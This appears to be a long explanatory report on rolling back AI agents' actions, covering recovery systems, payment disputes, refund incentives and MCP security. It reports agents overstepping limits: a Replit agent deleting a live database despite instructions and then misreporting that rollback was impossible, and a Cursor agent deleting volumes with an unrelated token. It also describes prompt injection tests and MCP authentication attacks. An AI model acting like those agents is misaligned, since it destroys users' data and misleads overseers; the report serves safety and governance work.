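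Sagas also become harder to run when several agents change the same data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that compensating for one agent's work may then require coordination with the others. It finds that rollback is the part of its design furthest ahead of what current production systems can do.

### Which actions can be undone

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, compensable if a further action can make up for it at an acceptable cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

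- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The user or agent can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Five common cases show how much depends on the circumstances:

| Action | What recovery can do | What it can't do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Return the file | Return edits made after the backup | Reversible |
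| Sending an email | Send a correction | Remove what the recipient has read | Irreversible |
| Leaking data | Replace leaked passwords | Make others delete their copies | Irreversible |
| Publishing a post | Take the post down | Reach readers who saved or remember it | Irreversible once someone has read it |
| Making a bank transfer | Return the money | Force a quick return if the recipient has spent it | Compensable, if the bank or recipient cooperates |

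Software can make an email reversible for a short time by delaying it. Gmail's "undo send" waits a few seconds before sending, and an agent's software could likewise hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. That would give a person or a monitor time to stop a bad one, but it would slow correspondence.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, adding one for actions with no effect and another for actions that are hard to recover from, for instance because an outside person has to help. They classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. About 62% of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change or send something, 115 are irreversible and 31 are fully restorable.

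These labels are drafts, and the numbers depend heavily on judgement. For example, reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether an edit that also notifies a colleague counts as a disclosure. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the 73 that differed were more severe. The draft labels may therefore understate how many actions are hard to undo.

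Opinions differ on whether anyone can reliably tell in advance which actions are reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the mix of reversible and irreversible actions in a task as fixed by the agent's tools and known before work begins. If so, software could decide from a tool's name when to ask for permission.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest that a tool's name isn't enough. In one set, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the earlier file removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both sets of changes, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row someone had since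 added to it.

Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium (Chrome's open-source base) and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor. Together, the tests show that the same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another, and that an action can stop being reversible as soon as someone builds on its result. The tests were small and used made-up data, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice.

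### Systems built to undo agents' work

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early argument in *GoEX* for building undo into agents' software. They observed that people find code hard to check before it runs, but often find its result much easier to judge. An agent could therefore act first and let the user check afterwards, provided the user can reverse the action or knows the damage is limited.

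GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. It can have a language model write a reverse command and test it on a small imitation of the database, or it can keep the transaction open until the user approves. Keeping the transaction open guarantees that an unapproved change can be undone, but it can delay other people who need the same data. The reverse command avoids this delay but depends on the model. Because the model also writes the imitation database, the same mistake could affect both and go unnoticed. For files, GoEX can use Git, a version control system that programmers use to keep old copies of code.

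For other online services, GoEX keeps a table that pairs each action with its reverse, such as sending and deleting a Slack message. If no pair exists, the model generates a reverse action, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action. Developers who need more certainty can restrict the agent to pairs they have checked.

When an action can't be undone, GoEX is designed to limit the damage. It searches the user's request for the names of services and gives the agent credentials only for those, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give it access to the user's bank. The agent can still make mistakes within the services it can access. In Patil and colleagues' main example, an assistant asked to send an email sends a sensitive one to the wrong person, and GoEX would have given it the credentials to do so. GoEX was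 a design with working code, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it performed.

STRATUS, first published in 2025, repairs faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR*, it groups an agent's actions into limited transactions, saves the state before each and keeps a list of what the agent has done. If a transaction raises the fault's severity score, an undo agent reverses it. Chen and colleagues, who built STRATUS, tested it on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of problems in which researchers cause faults in cloud software and agents try to fix them. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of undo. Cloud repair is also a favourable case for undo, because one operator controls most of the state that the agent changes.

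Waghmare and Sufi instead tested using reversibility to decide when an agent should stop and ask. Their software pauses before actions that are compensable or harder to undo. After an agent has read data, the software also treats any action that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks, one of which, AgentDojo, includes prompt injection attacks.

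The software would have paused before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where that action could be identified. A simple rule that pauses before every change would have done so in 18. The difference came entirely from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have paused 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule.

Still, that is about 1.6 pauses per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without one. People who face that many requests may approve them without reading. Backing up files before the agent added to them removed only one of the 1,904 pauses. The replay can't show whether users would have refused the harmful actions or what the agent would have done next.

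### Restoring the agent as well as the data

Rolling back an agent's memory can also lead it to repeat an action. If its operator returns it to a checkpoint from before it booked the hotel, the hotel still has the booking, but the agent no longer knows about it and may book another room with a new idempotency key.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context and environment together, while keeping notes on what the agent tried before. This works for files and programs the system controls. For actions outside the system, the agent needs a record that survives the rollback. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a tool that keeps a list of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what an agent can repeat after a restore.

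*Parallax* (2026) draws a similar boundary. It proposes saving enough state to reverse any destructive action, but only within the operator's own systems. For emails, published messages and requests to other companies, it relies on checks beforehand and recommends human approval when the action is irreversible. TCP needs no such division because the only state it has to repair is that of the connection between two machines running TCP.

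### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, even though Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission. When he asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

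Replit had kept an earlier copy of the data, and the agent was wrong about it. Users therefore need a way to see and restore backups without going through the agent that caused the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent testing code would no longer work on customers' data.

The second case was harder to repair. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of software from PocketOS, which serves car rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token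 also allowed deletions.

The deletion took nine seconds. It removed the live database and its recent backups, which were on the same volume, and left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data from its own disaster backups. Railway's website already delayed deletions so that customers could change their minds, but the older interface the agent used did not. Railway then added the delay to that interface too.

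In both cases, recovery depended on a copy that the agent couldn't delete. PocketOS had backups, but the agent's token let it delete them along with the original data. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse. Neither measure requires a better model or a new protocol. Both cases were favourable in that the loss was obvious within minutes and the data had not gone to anyone else.

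### Noticing the harm

Less obvious errors can take much longer to find. An agent that enters one wrong price a minute into a hotel's records will have made 1,440 errors by the time someone checks a day later. By then, guests have booked at those prices and staff have made other changes to the records. Restoring the previous day's copy could have reversed the errors in the first hour, but now it would also erase the staff's changes, so someone may have to correct all 1,440 errors separately.

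Victims may also not know who can stop the damage. The internet faced this problem in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that Bucknall and colleagues describe, disabled thousands of computers. Experts at several universities worked out how to stop it but had no agreed way to tell everyone else. Some sites had disconnected themselves for protection, so they could not receive emails explaining the fix.

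Within weeks, DARPA funded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Administrators could report an attack to it at any hour, and it put them in touch with experts and sent out warnings. It couldn't make anyone report or repair anything, but people had reason to contact it because it helped them and kept the names of affected sites confidential. Many countries and companies later set up their own teams.

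This worked in part because most of the machines involved had an identifiable administrator, which agents lack. Chan and colleagues note that if the agent in an incident was anonymous, the victim may have nothing useful to report, and they suggest including an agent ID when there is one. They also point to aviation, where confidential reports let airlines learn from mistakes without public embarrassment. They expect, however, that holding companies accountable will take some government intervention. In 2025, they found that several civil society groups collected reports of AI incidents, but nothing committed companies or governments to act on them.

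Reports can also make it possible to undo harm beyond the first victim. If a malicious message is spreading from agent to agent, whoever runs the channel could delete the unread copies, provided the report comes quickly and there is a way to find them. Patil and colleagues suggest giving each agent's transactions an identifier that a service could use to trace them and perhaps roll them back. A hotel that received this identifier in a complaint could look for every booking from the same faulty task.

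Most of this remains to be built. Developers have made more progress on identifying agents and carrying their messages than on detecting and repairing the harm they do. Monitoring still takes place mainly inside individual companies' systems. Research has the same gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. These mechanisms included correcting an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The last kind was even rarer.

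## Reversing payments and deciding who bears the loss

When an agent books the wrong room, cancelling the booking may not get the money back. The buyer's right to a refund depends more on the law and contracts that govern the payment than on the technology that moved the money.

### One room, two ways to pay

Suppose Ana has a US credit card, and her statement shows a 300-euro charge for a hotel room that the hotel never provided. U.S. Code's *Correction of billing errors*, a section of federal law dating from 1974, gives her a right to dispute it:

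1. Ana writes to the company that issued her card, which must receive her letter within 60 days of sending the statement.
2. The issuer acknowledges the letter within 30 days.
3. Within two billing cycles, and never more than 90 days, the issuer either corrects the bill or investigates and explains in writing why it is right.

Meanwhile, the issuer can't try to collect the disputed amount. The detailed rules are in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. Ana doesn't have to complain to the hotel first. If the issuer credits her account, it can't take the money back after the deadline, even if new evidence favours the hotel.

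Under the card networks' rules, the issuer can usually recover its loss from the hotel's bank, which recovers it from the hotel. This is called a chargeback. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a merchant facing a claim of unauthorised use can keep the money if it proves the payment was properly authorised and authenticated. The law firm asks how a merchant could prove this when an agent made the purchase.

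Ana's agent could instead pay through x402, a protocol that puts payment inside a web request. The hotel's server replies to the first request with a price. The agent signs a payment and resends the request, and a company known as a facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain in about a second. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

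Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company where x402 began, says the two main types of payment, a fixed price and a variable price up to a ceiling, are irreversible once settled. The hotel can refund Ana with a new transfer, but no card issuer can refund her, so she would have to persuade the hotel or go to court. Coinbase acknowledges that this protects sellers from fraudulent reversals but leaves buyers to choose carefully whom they pay. Its software lets buyers cap each payment and their total spending, and restrict whom they pay.

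IETF's *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, notes that the basic x402 protocol has only three messages: the price, the signed payment and the confirmation. None of them opens a dispute. But stablecoins don't rule out reversal. Coinbase's *Authorize a payment session with x402* describes placing a hold on the buyer's funds, which the merchant collects later. If Ana spent the same stablecoins through a payment card, the card network's dispute rules would apply.

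### What the buyer signed

Card systems have no category for purchases that software makes on an absent cardholder's instructions, as tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) points out. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is meant to fill this gap with signed records called mandates. Version 0.2 covers purchases made while the user is away. Google released it on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

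AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. If Ana is away, her hotel booking would go roughly like this:

1. The agent writes down what it thinks she wants, such as a room in Porto from Friday to Sunday for up to 300 euros. Ana approves this on a screen that no language model controls. The result is a pair of "open" mandates, which contain her limits and the agent's public key.
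2. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel signs an exact description of the order.
3. The agent signs a pair of "closed" mandates, which are tied to that order by its hash.
4. The hotel's software compares the order with Ana's limits. The payment companies do the same for the payment. Ordinary code has to make these checks, and it must reject any limit it doesn't recognise.
5. The hotel and the payment companies return signed receipts.

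When Ana is present, she sees the finished order and approves it herself. A hotel that is unsure what she wants can also ask her to come back and confirm, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

The card networks have their own schemes. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Mastercard tokens that link a particular agent to a customer's account and permissions, and Visa credentials that banks can verify while approving a payment.

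AP2's mandates and receipts are meant as evidence, but version 0.2 leaves dispute handling to others. Massar objects in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that a customer can't use AP2 to start a return or dispute without going through an agent. That would be awkward for Ana if she had stopped using the agent because of its mistake.

### When an authorised agent buys the wrong thing

The documentation for AP2's first version included a guide to the evidence available in common disputes. The guide wasn't binding, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. The first, second and fourth cases below come from the guide. The last column gives only the likely result.

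| What went wrong | What the records show | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approved an order for the wrong room | Her signature on that order | Ana |
| The agent spent 350 euros against a limit of 300 | An order that breaks her limits | Whoever should have refused it |
| The agent kept to every limit but chose a noisy room | Nothing wrong | Ana, unless the hotel allows cancellation |
| The hotel took the money and provided no room | A payment without proof of service | The hotel |

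The third case is the hardest for Ana. Mandates, like her delegation tokens, can't enforce a wish as vague as "quiet".

US card law probably wouldn't help her either. Under the CFPB's regulation, a charge is an error if someone made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card, but Ana told her agent to book a room. A charge is also an error if the buyer gets something different from what was agreed, but the hotel supplied what the agent ordered. Complaints about the quality of something the buyer has accepted don't count as errors.

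The regulation refers to a *person* with authority, and an AI agent is not a person. A court could avoid that problem by treating the agent as Ana's tool, as the appeals court did with Perplexity's assistant, and the charge would then be hers. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI.

### How easy reversal should be

Generous refunds would encourage people to delegate more. Chan and colleagues list lack of recourse as a barrier to useful adoption of agents. Ana might trust an agent with 50 euros if she had to bear the loss from its mistakes, but with 800 if she could get the money back.

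Merchants would bear much of the cost. Chan and colleagues point out that shops struggle to predict demand if customers undo orders at highly variable rates. A hotel with 20 rooms that expects two cancellations a night can take 22 bookings. If the number swings between none and six, the hotel will turn guests away on some nights and leave rooms empty on others.

Easy reversal also helps dishonest customers. A guest could enjoy the stay and then seek a refund by blaming the agent for booking it. If a hotel spends 270 euros to provide a 300-euro stay, it needs the profit from nine honest bookings to make up for one such refund. Signed mandates help the hotel against a guest who denies approving the booking. They help much less if the refund rules also cover honest misunderstandings, since only the guest knows what they had in mind.

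If a refund rule puts every loss on merchants, they can respond by refusing agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants that can't prove authorisation to block agents with their existing fraud controls. Such a rule could therefore make people more confident in their agents while reducing the number of places they can use them.

### Why a free refund discourages checking

Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks could create moral hazard, where people take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose an agent wastes the full price on 1% of its 300-euro purchases, an average loss of 3 euros per purchase. Checking each purchase would catch every mistake and cost 2 euros, or about six minutes of a person's time at 20 euros an hour.

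Without the check, the average loss is 3 euros per purchase, so checking saves 1 euro. But the user's choice depends on how much of the loss they bear. A deductible is the part of each loss that the user must pay.

| Refund rule | User's average loss without checking | Cost of checking | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 3 euros | 2 euros | Checks |
| Full refund | Nothing | 2 euros | Skips the check |
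| Refund with a 100-euro deductible | 1 euro | 2 euros | Skips the check |
| Refund with a 250-euro deductible | 2.50 euros | 2 euros | Checks |

With full refunds, a million purchases would produce about 10,000 mistakes costing 3 million euros, which 2 million euros of checking would have prevented.

A deductible *D* makes checking worthwhile to the user when *pD* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a mistake and *c* is the cost of a check. Here, the deductible must be above 200 euros. A check that caught only 80% of mistakes would still be worth making, but the deductible would have to exceed 250 euros, leaving the user with little protection against the mistakes the check misses.

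Chan and colleagues suggest premiums, deductibles and co-payments as conditions for using rollbacks. In this example, a co-payment would have to make the user bear more than two-thirds of the loss. A flat premium wouldn't change the user's behaviour, because the user pays it with or without checking. To change it, the premium would have to rise after each claim.

If the agent's error rate fell to 0.5%, the average loss would be 1.50 euros, so the 2-euro check would no longer be worth making. A full refund would then not harm the user's incentives, but somebody would still have to pay for it.

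### Who pays for refunds

Charging a hotel that fails to provide a room gives it a reason to do better, but the hotel can do very little to stop Ana's agent from misreading a map. The company that runs the agent can improve the software. If it could halve the error rate for 50 cents per purchase, that would prevent 1.50 euros in losses, but the company has much less reason to spend the money if hotels or customers bear those losses.

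This favours making the agent company pay for its software's mistakes, with the user paying a deductible on those they could reasonably have caught. The company could recover the cost through its fees or buy insurance. Chan and colleagues also ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on the agent's measured reliability, which would give safer agents a commercial advantage.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If each of a million purchases had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, there would almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300 mistakes, so an insurer could set aside slightly more than 3 million euros. But many agents may share one model. If a faulty update or a widespread prompt injection spoiled all million purchases, the loss would be 300 million euros. An insurer would probably cap its payments for a single event, and a small agent company couldn't cover the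 rest. Governments would then have to choose between leaving the loss with users and merchants and covering it with public money.

### Promises that nobody can undo

Refunds can also prevent agreements that both sides want. Suppose a hotel has one room left. Ana's agent offers 300 euros for it, while another guest offers 280 euros and can't cancel. If Ana can get a full refund even when it's too late to resell the room, her offer is worth more to the hotel only if the chance of such a late cancellation is below about 7%. The hotel doesn't know that chance, so it may choose the other guest even if Ana intends to come.

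A commitment device such as escrow would reassure the hotel. Ana's agent could pay a third party or a smart contract, which would release the money when she checked in. Chan and colleagues expect software-based devices to be more useful to agents in the short term than devices that rely on human social norms. They also warn that an agent that misunderstands its user could commit money to something the user doesn't want.

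Commitment devices therefore conflict with rollback. The hotel can't rely on Ana's promise if she can always undo it, but without any way to undo it, she is stuck with her agent's mistakes.

The two sides can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing beforehand on when a payment can be reversed. Chan and colleagues suggest that two agents could agree to reverse a payment if an independent monitor finds that one had manipulated the other with a jailbreak. Ana and the hotel could agree that the money goes to the hotel 48 hours after check-in unless an arbiter finds that the room differs from the signed description. The hotel would then know that Ana couldn't cancel just because she had changed her mind or found a cheaper room.

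Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, has designed a smart contract called Refund Protocol for arrangements like this. Eco, a stablecoin payments company, dates it to 2025. The contract holds the money for a fixed period. An arbiter can refund it to an address the payer chose at the start or release it to the seller, but can't send it anywhere else or hold it indefinitely. This limits what a dishonest arbiter can do but doesn't prevent careless decisions.

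A condition of this kind works only if a third party can verify it and neither side controls the result. "The room is on the wrong street" meets both requirements, but "Ana is disappointed" would let her cancel whenever she liked.

### The trades cancelled after 6 May 2010

The US stock market's "flash crash" on May 6, 2010, which involved automated trading, led to a mass reversal of trades. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, describes how a large investor used an automated program that afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price or time. Prices fell sharply, many other traders withdrew, and some shares briefly traded for a penny or for $100,000.

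Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. After the market closed, the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, agreed to cancel all these trades under their existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades.

For a share that had cost $40 at 2:40, the cut-off was $16. Someone who sold at $15 got the shares back, while someone who sold at $17 had to accept a loss of more than half. Cancellation could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $35 had the purchase cancelled but still had to deliver the shares. If that meant buying them again at $40, the trader lost $5 a share instead of making $20.

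The rules allowed cancellation, but the exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after the crash. Many traders told the regulators that the process hadn't been transparent. According to the official report, uncertainty about which trades will stand can make people less willing to trade. In September 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved rules with fixed thresholds. In an event involving more than 20 stocks, for example, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from the reference price.

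Agents' purchases would be harder to cancel on this scale. Everyone trading on an exchange had accepted its rules, and the exchanges had detailed records. US share trades also took three business days to settle at the time, so the exchanges could cancel most of them before any money or shares changed hands. An x402 payment settles in about a second. Holding large or unusual payments would allow some time to cancel them, but sellers would have to wait for their money.

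### Proving which terms applied

Two agents that meet online usually lack the kind of shared rulebook an exchange provides. The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol (LCP), launched in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger, would fill part of this gap.

A draft published before the launch put the information in one file at a fixed address on the seller's website, an arrangement that Legal Context Protocol compared to robots.txt. The sample file linked to the terms and the returns service, included a hash of the terms, and specified how and where disputes would be resolved.

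The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how the record works. Before paying, the buyer's agent fetches the terms and checks them against the hash quoted for that deal. The hash then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either side can recompute the hash from its copy to prove which version applied. This works only if at least one side has kept the text, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

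LCP would help Ana if the hotel quietly changed its cancellation policy after she booked. It wouldn't refund her or make an agreement enforceable, and it can't block a payment made on bad terms, so her agent would have to read the terms properly before accepting them.

The arbitration association has a commercial interest in agents' contracts sending disputes to arbitration, although LCP lets the parties choose another method. According to the draft, the right choice depends partly on the value of the deal and the cost of pursuing a claim. If arbitration over a 300-euro room cost 400 euros, Ana could lose money by pursuing a refund even if she proved that the hotel owed her one. For a purchase that small, escrow with a simple refund condition would protect her better.

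## How internet standards were adopted, and who decides on agent standards

A hotel gains little from publishing its terms in the Legal Context Protocol's format until agents read it, and agent developers have little reason to support the format until many hotels use it. Agent IDs and payment mandates face the same obstacle. Several internet standards did too, and even fixes that worked could take a long time to spread.

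### Four standards and how far they got

Bucknall and colleagues trace the adoption of four internet standards:

| Standard | Problem it addresses | Published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Outsiders can read or change web traffic | 2000 | Nearly all pages that people open in Chrome |
| IPv6 | IPv4 has too few addresses | 1998 | About half of internet users |
| DNSSEC | Attackers can forge DNS answers | 2005 | Less than 10% |
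| RPKI | Networks can announce routes they don't have | 2012 | About half of announced routes |

HTTPS has been adopted most widely, but most of its growth came late. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS at all. According to Google, the share of pages loaded over HTTPS in Chrome reached about 95% around 2020.

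DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) adds signatures to DNS answers, but most domains don't use it. The Agent Name Service's Silver and Gold checks depend on these signatures, so those domains can't currently get past Bronze.

RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) addresses the weakness that took YouTube offline on 24 February 2008. Pakistan's government had ordered internet providers to block the site. YouTube announced a route to a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced its own route to 256 of them, including the website's, so that its customers' requests would be discarded. The route also reached its international provider, PCCW, which passed it on to other networks. When two routes cover the same address, routers choose the one for the smaller block, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and was discarded. YouTube recovered some of it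 after about 80 minutes by announcing a route to the same 256 addresses. The rest returned about an hour later, when PCCW withdrew the false route.

With RPKI, whoever holds a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce it and how small a piece that network may announce. If YouTube had been able to publish such a record, PCCW could have recognised the Pakistani route as invalid and dropped it. But this would have worked only if YouTube had signed a record and PCCW had checked it. RPKI verifies only the network at the end of a route, so an attacker can still invent a path that ends at the right network.

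### Why first movers lose money

Suppose RPKI costs a network 10,000 euros a year and would save it 40,000 if every other network used it too. If the saving grows in proportion to the share of other networks taking part, a network gains by joining only once more than a quarter of the others have joined. In general, the share must exceed *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost and *b* is the full benefit. Below that point, each network does better by waiting, even though each would gain 30,000 euros a year if they all joined.

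Early adopters of IPv6 had the added burden of running IPv4 as well, because a machine that uses only IPv6 can't exchange packets directly with one that uses only IPv4. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that people judge the price of security against the insecure version they already have. Someone who would have paid for a secure system if it were the only choice may refuse to pay extra to replace an insecure one.

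HTTPS should have spread more easily, because browsers already supported it and any website could switch alone. But certificates cost money, installing one was hard even for experts, and a site that kept using HTTP lost almost nothing. Apart from shops, which had to follow the payment card rules, most sites did nothing. Three changes then made switching more attractive:

- Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began giving away certificates in 2015, with software that obtains and renews them automatically.
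- Browsers began warning users about sites without HTTPS. Since 2018, Chrome has labelled all such sites "Not secure".
- The US government ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

These changes came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects. Chan notes that better processors had also reduced the computing power that encryption took up.

The browser warnings worked because a few companies make the browsers that nearly everyone uses. Those companies could pressure millions of site owners to switch from HTTP to HTTPS without their agreement. No company has that power over the tens of thousands of networks that exchange routes, which may partly explain why RPKI has spread more slowly.

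### MCP's growth and its first repairs

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools created by February 2026. Based on downloads, it estimates that tools which change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use over 16 months. A security flaw can therefore do more direct damage now than when most tools only read or analysed data.

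By April 2026, monthly downloads of MCP's software kits exceeded 110 million, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the Linux Foundation body that has overseen MCP since December 2025. The figure overstates how many developers chose MCP, because other popular kits download MCP's kits automatically.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that such growth could leave MCP with a security deficit like the internet's, a backlog of weaknesses that are costly to fix. MCP has already needed a large repair to the way an agent's software registers with a server.

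In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application with a service in advance and gives the web address where the service should send login codes. This is impractical for MCP, where any client may connect to any of thousands of servers. In March 2025, MCP's maintainers recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself when it connects. If the server accepts any address, an attacker can register a client with their own address and send a user a login link. When the user approves the login, the code goes to the attacker.

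In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found flaws in dynamic registration on 115 of the 119 servers they tested (96.6%). They started with 7,973 live servers on the public internet and kept those that used dynamic registration and that they could test from start to finish. They had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, so the tested servers were probably less secure than average. The result is good evidence that developers struggle to use dynamic registration safely, but it doesn't show that 96.6% of all MCP servers have these flaws.

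Zhou and colleagues also found that about 41% of all 7,973 servers let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

In November 2025, MCP's maintainers made the preferred method one in which the client's identifier is a web address where its maker publishes the client's details, including where login codes may go. They kept the older method, dynamic registration, as a fallback so that older software would still work. A server that accepts dynamic registration therefore remains open to attacks on that method, even if every legitimate client has switched to the new one.

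### The dispute over local servers

An MCP client can also start a server as a program on the user's computer, using a command from a settings file. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can change the settings can therefore run any program on the machine.

One proposed fix would let clients start only verified servers that come with a published description. Anthropic replied that the issue was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy and leaves the application's developer to protect them. MCP's maintainers then stated this position explicitly in the project's security policy.

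Anthropic's position is reasonable if only the user can edit the file, since someone who can already change settings on a computer can often do other damage. It is weaker if an installer or a hijacked coding agent can edit the file too. The fix would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a description. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to show that such a change becomes harder to coordinate with each new server.

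### How strong the case for a deficit is

MCP's July 2026 release is evidence that the protocol can still change. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls it a break with the earlier standard, particularly for companies that run a server on many machines at once. But those companies had a direct reason to upgrade because the new version makes such servers easier to run, whereas a security fix often has no such benefit for its user.

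Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, but they don't claim to have shown that there already is one, and they call for studies to measure it. They acknowledge that many of the weaknesses are in the agents and have no reliable technical fix. This limits the comparison with HTTPS, because website owners had a working solution for two decades before most of them used it, while no complete defence against prompt injection yet exists for MCP's users.

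Where a fix does exist, Bucknall and colleagues suggest adapting the measures that worked for HTTPS:

| Measure for HTTPS | Why it worked | Possible version for MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Free certificates | They made switching cheap | Free, automatic scanning and certification of servers |
| Browser warnings | They made staying with HTTP costly | A warning in the official kits when an agent connects to an uncertified server |
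| Government mandate | It didn't depend on each site's own incentives | A rule at large companies or agencies that critical servers need certification |

A security warning is useful only if it is based on a reliable check. Browsers can check in milliseconds whether a site uses HTTPS, but no quick test can establish that a tool server is honest. The Postmark email server began secretly copying users' messages after 15 harmless versions, so it might well have passed an early scan.

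### How the IETF chooses its leaders

Warnings and defaults depend on whoever controls the protocol and its software, and for agents this control is divided. According to Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), the IETF is working on signed requests from bots and on a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may use their content, but not on how to enforce those statements. Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the standards bodies than one might expect. MCP and A2A are both under the AAIF, which A2A joined in August 2026.

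The IETF has no formal members. Anyone can join a working group, and people take part as individuals, not as representatives of companies or governments. Groups decide on proposals by rough consensus instead of voting. The chair judges whether a group has reached consensus, sometimes after asking people to hum for or against, and must make sure the group has addressed any objections.

A nominating committee fills most of the senior posts:

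1. People volunteer for the committee. They can qualify, for instance, by attending three of the last five IETF meetings.
2. The organisers draw ten of them at random, using a method that outsiders can check. No more than two may have the same employer.
3. For one year, the ten choose leaders for bodies such as the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which gives final approval to standards. Most leaders serve two-year terms.
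4. If 20 qualified participants petition to remove a leader, another randomly chosen committee considers the case. It can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority.

Random selection makes it hard for a company to control who picks the leaders, but it doesn't affect who can afford to do the work. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, and people from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of the IETF's drafts. Critics also say that the IETF's confrontational style shuts out non-profit organisations. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a few thousand unrepresentative engineers make decisions about systems that billions of people use.

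### Who controls the AAIF and MCP

The AAIF's highest tier, Platinum, has eight members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the Governing Board and one to the Technical Committee. The charter allows no more than eight Platinum members, and the same companies have filled the tier since the launch.

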